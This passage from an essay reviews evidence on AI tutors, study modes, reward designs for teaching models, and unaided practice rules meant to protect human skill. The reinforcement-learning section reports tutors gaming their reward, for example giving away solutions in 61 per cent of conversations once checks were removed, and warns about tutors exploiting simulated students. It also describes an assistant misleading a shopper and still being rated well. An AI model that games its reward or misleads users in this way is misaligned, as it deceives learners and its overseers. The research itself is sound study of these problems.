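There are less drastic remedies than taking the software away, which would protect the medical student's training but leave the clinic's patients worse off. Designers can change how an assistant offers help, developers can change what they reward when training it, and schools and employers can have people do some of their work without it. Most of the evidence from real learners is about how the assistant offers help.

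### Help that leaves the work to the user

The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school prevented most of the loss on the exam, but pupils learned no more from it than from their books. Other tutors have done better. Riva and colleagues describe a trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025), in which 194 physics students took some lessons with an AI tutor and some in an active-learning class. They learned more from the tutor, and in less time, though the tests came immediately after each lesson.

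An assistant can also comment on work that the user does herself. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues tested this with 968 Americans in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026). Each participant had three four-minute text conversations with an AI playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. The participants wrote all the supportive replies. Between conversations, some received comments on their replies from an AI coach, some watched two short videos by a human coach, some got both, and some got neither.

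A language model scored the conversations on six behaviours. Three were desirable, such as acknowledging the other person's feelings, and three were not, such as giving unwanted advice. Fan puts the improvement from AI coaching at 0.98 standard deviations. Kumar and colleagues also counted the people whose scores rose by more than measurement error could explain:

| Training | People who reliably improved |
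|---|---|
| None | 2.9% |
| Videos | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 21.6% |
| AI coach and videos | 26.3% |

The average gain was large, but nearly four in five people who had only the AI coach did not clearly improve. The coach taught much the same principles that the scoring model used, so people might have learned only how to score well. Kumar and colleagues checked this by asking other people to compare pairs of conversations, and those people's choices broadly agreed with the scores. The later conversations took place in the same session as the coaching, so the result is good evidence of quick improvement but not of a lasting skill.

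Asking people to reflect, without telling them anything, seems to work less well. *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) describes the semester-long feedback trial mentioned earlier, in which students on a programming course received AI feedback on drafts of study materials they wrote, such as multiple-choice questions. Students revised 12.1 per cent of drafts after reflective questions alone, 21.1 per cent after direct suggestions and 27.5 per cent after a mixture. The difference between direct and mixed feedback could be due to chance.

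More revision did not lead to better work; the finished materials were about equally good in all three groups. Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that many drafts were already good. They did not test what the students could do later without feedback, so the trial can't show which kind of feedback taught the students most.

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) also found that reflection worked better with feedback. The five-week trial randomly varied what trainee therapists did after each practice session. When they reflected on particular remarks they had made and got AI feedback, they rated the practice 1.29 points more useful on a seven-point scale than when they reflected on the whole session without feedback. Reflecting on particular remarks without feedback made no clear difference. People can misjudge how useful practice is, however, and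 the trainees gave ratings for only 91 of 171 sessions.

AI can also help the teacher instead of the student. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, had teaching assistants review and edit AI suggestions before sending feedback to students. In a course with 354 students, this feedback led to revised essays that were half a standard deviation better than those revised with feedback the assistants wrote without AI. The students still did their own revising, but the study measured the revised essays, not later essays written without feedback. The approach also takes staff time that an automatic tutor would save.

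### Trials of study modes

AI companies have built some of these ideas into their products. ChatGPT's study mode asks guiding questions and checks understanding instead of just answering. At launch, it used the ordinary model with extra instructions. OpenAI said this approach let it improve study mode quickly but also led to some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial with more than 300 college students. Some studied with one of two versions of study mode, and the others used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube. Students with study mode scored about 15 per cent higher on a microeconomics exam. On a neuroscience exam, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

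Google ran a larger trial of Guided Learning, a similar feature of its Gemini assistant, with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). Half the classes were meant to use the feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks, and the rest had normal lessons. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. With the margin of error, the difference could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49.

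Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2.1 per cent of its messages and asked guiding questions in 76.4 per cent. Teachers planned each lesson, had pupils work in pairs and led a discussion afterwards, so the gain came from the whole arrangement and not only from the software. The gain was larger for pupils who started with more skill, rising by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of initial skill. This implies a gain of only about 0.06 standard deviations for a pupil one standard deviation below average.

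Both companies tested their own products, and neither compared its study mode with the ordinary version of the same assistant. The trials therefore suggest that students can learn well with these modes, but not that the modes teach better than an ordinary chatbot would in the same lessons.

### Rewarding a tutor for what the student can do next

Instructions can only steer a model that developers have already trained to answer. Liu and colleagues argue that surface changes won't be enough and that developers should optimise for people's long-term capability. Several research teams have tried to do this with reinforcement learning, using a second AI model as the student.

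*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a tutor that was rewarded when the student could solve the problem after the conversation. Because the student could still see the conversation, the tutor could earn this reward by stating the answer. The training therefore included a second reward for good teaching, as judged by other models, and a weight to balance the two.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test instead. Their method, EDUARDO, works like this:

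1. Take a pair of problems with the same structure but different numbers or a different story, such as 5/6 − 1/4 and 7/8 − 1/3.
2. Have the student model attempt the second problem 16 times without help, and record its success rate, $p_{\text{pre}}$.
3. Let the tutor and student discuss the first problem for up to 22 turns.
4. Replace everything the tutor wrote with "(hidden)", leaving only the student's own words.
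5. Have the student attempt the second problem 16 more times with these notes, and record its success rate, $p_{\text{post}}$.
6. Reward the tutor for the improvement, unless a judge model finds that it said something false or gave away the solution. In that case, give it a penalty.
7. Adjust the tutor to make high-scoring conversations more likely, and repeat with other problems.

When the student improves, the reward is the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

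$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

If the student goes from 4 correct attempts out of 16 to 10, $\Delta$ is 0.375 divided by 0.75, or 0.5. Going from 12 to 14 also gives 0.5, because the number of failures halves in both cases. The method reduces the reward for long conversations because they would take a lot of compute to run.

Step 4 alone doesn't stop the tutor from giving answers, even though they no longer help the student on the test. When Macina and colleagues removed the checks in step 6, the tutor gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations, and the student improved just as much. Giving the answer neither raised nor lowered the tutor's reward, so training didn't remove the habit.

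With the full method, the tutors did well on outside tests of teaching. A scoring model rated the smallest tutor's replies above those of human teachers 78 per cent of the time, up from 30 per cent before training. For the largest tutor, the figure rose from 82 to 89 per cent. The largest tutor also asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often, although this was not part of the reward.

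But training also removed the tutor's habit of gradually withdrawing help and setting independent work, as good teachers do. Each conversation covered one problem, so withdrawing help brought no benefit before the reward was calculated. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result. A reward for a learner's later skill can still miss benefits that appear only after the test.

The training involved no human learners, and a student model's notes are not a human memory. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that a tutor can learn the wrong thing without anyone noticing if the simulated student is easy to exploit. One response is to make the simulation more realistic. *StudentSim* (2026) trained a simulated student on data from real learners, and experts judged the resulting tutor more accurate and better at guiding. However, the tutor was rewarded for how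 much the student's answer improved with its guidance, which is assisted performance. *PEARL* (2026) instead rewards a tutor for following principles of good teaching, as judged by another model. This reward measures how the tutor behaves but not what anyone learns.

Adak and colleagues reviewed about 88 studies of AI tutors. Of these, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured any later result for the learner or the task. One encouraging exception is a five-month high-school trial by Chung and colleagues (2026), in which a system used reinforcement learning to choose what each pupil should practise next but did not do the work for them. Those pupils did better on an unaided final exam than pupils who had the same kind of practice in a fixed order.

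### Ratings after the consequences are known

A user who rates an assistant at the end of a conversation is partly predicting how things will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. If a shop's AI assistant wrongly tells a customer that a television has the feature she wants, she may rate the assistant highly and discover the mistake only when the television arrives.

In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues collected *hindsight feedback*, ratings given after the evaluator has seen the outcome. They simulated the outcomes with a language model to avoid waiting for real ones. Models trained on this feedback gave better advice about shopping, restaurants and courses than models trained on immediate ratings, and users in a human study were more likely to achieve their goals.

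The equivalent for a homework assistant would be to ask a pupil to rate it after her exam. She might then give a lower rating to an assistant that gave her all the answers, if she realised that this was why she failed. Simulating the outcome would be harder than with a television, because the simulator would have to predict how much she had learned, and there is little data on that.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a broader proposal. They argue that AI companies should offer at least one optional mode that they optimise for users' long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. They describe three kinds of training signal:

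- The cheapest scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty instead of reassuring her too soon.
- A more expensive one uses a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out.
- The most expensive compares whole conversations after following up with users, and favours those that led to less regret or greater clarity.

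The signals that are easier to collect are also proxies, and researchers would have to check them against later outcomes. The proposal has not been tested as a whole. It also covers only emotional support and advice about life, and treats immediate preferences as a reasonable target for coding. That seems right for an experienced programmer in a hurry, but Shen and Tamkin's results suggest it could be wrong for someone learning a new library.

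### Rewarding what a user can bring about

Another possible target is *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's choices affect what happens next. If $A$ is her action and $S'$ is the resulting state of the world, her empowerment is

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and the maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If each of four actions reliably leads to a different result, her empowerment is two bits. If they all lead to the same result, it is zero.

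Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their assistant completes code that is easy to predict and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31 per cent higher rate.

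This leaves decisions to the user, which is probably good for learning, but Ellis and colleagues did not test how well users work unaided. Empowerment doesn't measure this either. An assistant that carries out any request lets its user bring about many more results, so her empowerment can rise while she forgets how to do the work. To optimise for unaided skill, a developer would have to calculate her empowerment without the assistant.

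### Regular work without AI

Schools and employers can act without waiting for better assistants. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a rule that people handle a fixed share of cases without an assistant would keep their skill from falling to zero.

How often they would need to practise is less clear. If accuracy fell at the monthly rate found in the recent meta-analysis of skills that involve movement, someone who practised every three months would lose about a quarter of a standard deviation between sessions. Other skills may fade faster or more slowly.

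Aviation has long had such rules. American airlines can't assign a pilot to a type of aircraft unless the pilot has made at least three take-offs and landings in that type in the past 90 days. Since 2019 they have also had to train pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, including slow flight and instrument departures and arrivals. In a 2013 safety alert, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged but did not require airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions allow.

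American radiologists who read mammograms must interpret at least 960 every two years. That rule keeps them reading, but a radiologist who just agreed with her software 960 times might meet it. Britain's breast-screening programme uses PERFORMS, a scheme in which readers interpret sets of difficult cases whose outcomes are known. Such a scheme could test unaided skill without risk to patients if readers did it without software.

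Days without AI might not be enough. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study did nearly half of their procedures without AI, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If they had got used to waiting for the software's marks, they may have needed feedback on what they missed as well as more practice.

Riva and colleagues recommend that people attempt a task before consulting AI, but only while they are still learning it, because otherwise the rule may just slow them down. They also propose *calibrated friction*, which might require only people whose initial skill is below a set level to make their own judgement first. Both proposals are untested. The nearest evidence comes from experiments collected by Contractor and Reyes, in which steering learners to do more themselves raised later scores in four of six cases.

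An hour of unaided practice takes up 2.5 per cent of a 40-hour week, though less working time is lost if the practice also produces useful work. In a hospital, handling real cases without helpful software could also harm patients, which is a reason to practise on old cases or in a simulator.

### Teaching to the unaided test

A score for unaided skill is also a proxy. The pupils in Texarkana got no help during their final test, and their scores were still misleading. Removing the assistant stops it from supplying answers during the test, but a teacher or tutoring product can still prepare people narrowly for it.

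Examiners can make this harder, though each safeguard has a gap:

| Way to raise the score without much skill | Safeguard | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Cramming just before the test | Test weeks later, without notice | People can cram again if they guess the date |
| Memorising particular answers | Set unfamiliar problems | Tutors can drill the examiner's favourite types of problem |
| Adjusting a product until its users pass | Audit it with a test the developer never uses for tuning | Developers can learn from repeated audit results |
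| Neglecting topics that are not on the test | Choose topics at random from the whole subject | Anything outside the subject |

The audit is useful because its results can differ from those of the main test, as they did when Anthropic trained models on dilemmas like those in its test. It stays useful only while nobody optimises for it. A company that tries twenty versions of a tutor and releases the one with the best audit score is optimising for the audit too.

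EDUARDO has similar gaps. Its test uses a new problem and hides the tutor's words, but not the student's. A tutor could therefore score well by dictating a method for the student to write out. The check against giving away solutions should catch obvious cases, but it depends on another AI model's judgement.

The safeguards still make an unaided score a much better target than assisted output. A learner who does well on unfamiliar problems several weeks later usually has much of the skill the test is meant to measure.

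Some things remain hard to test, such as whether someone will keep trying when a problem is difficult, or will choose to study the subject again. OpenAI is developing a set of measures that includes persistence and motivation, and is studying it with nearly 20,000 students in Estonia. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of a company inventing a new measure to show that its product works. The worry is reasonable, since the developer could choose measures on which its product does well. But exam scores leave out persistence and motivation, and having outsiders choose and run new measures, as Google did for its mathematics tests, would be better than avoiding them.

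### Would people choose it?

A company that optimised for users' unaided skill might lose customers to one whose assistant simply gave answers. Most people in Liu and colleagues' second experiment used the assistant mainly for answers. Fan cites an Anthropic analysis of 574,740 student conversations. In nearly half of them, students gave an instruction and took the result with little further engagement. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface made them think first, but liked that interface less.

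Optional help with learning may also go unused. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) compared ways of offering feedback on students' drafts. When AI help was optional, students used it for only 1 per cent of drafts. When the software showed them suggestions and had them decide which to act on, they made about 0.6 more revisions per draft.

In Sierra Leone, by contrast, 69 per cent of pupils in the Gemini classes used it for at least the 12 hours requested, and pupils mainly sought direct answers in only 5 per cent of conversations. Their teachers had made Gemini part of the lesson. A school or employer that pays for an assistant has more reason than a hurried user to care about later skill, and could ask for evidence of that skill before buying. This won't help much if pupils can open an ordinary chatbot on their phones, so the school may still need supervised work.

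Users sometimes like AI systems that hold back. Programmers liked the assistant that left decisions to them, and Cursor's users accepted a larger share of its suggestions when it made fewer. But these products held back suggestions that users often didn't want. A tutor sometimes has to withhold an answer the user wants, which is harder to sell.

It may also be paternalistic. An adult who asks for the answer to a fraction problem may have a good reason, and a company has no general right to decide that she should practise instead. Someone with a disability may be unable to take part without the answer. Anderson and colleagues reply that people should choose the mode themselves, that the assistant should briefly explain any pushback, and that users should be able to overrule it. They acknowledge that defaults and labels would still influence people.

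This is a good answer for adults, though a mode that people can leave with one click may make little difference when they are tired and the work is due. A user could make switching harder for herself in advance, for example by asking the assistant to withhold full solutions until after her exam. She, rather than the company, would then be limiting her later choices.

The case for withholding answers is stronger with children, whose teachers already decide when they may use calculators. Adults can decide for themselves, but they need to know what they are choosing. An occasional test without the assistant, with results only the user can see, would let them see more clearly how the assistant affects their skill without withholding answers.
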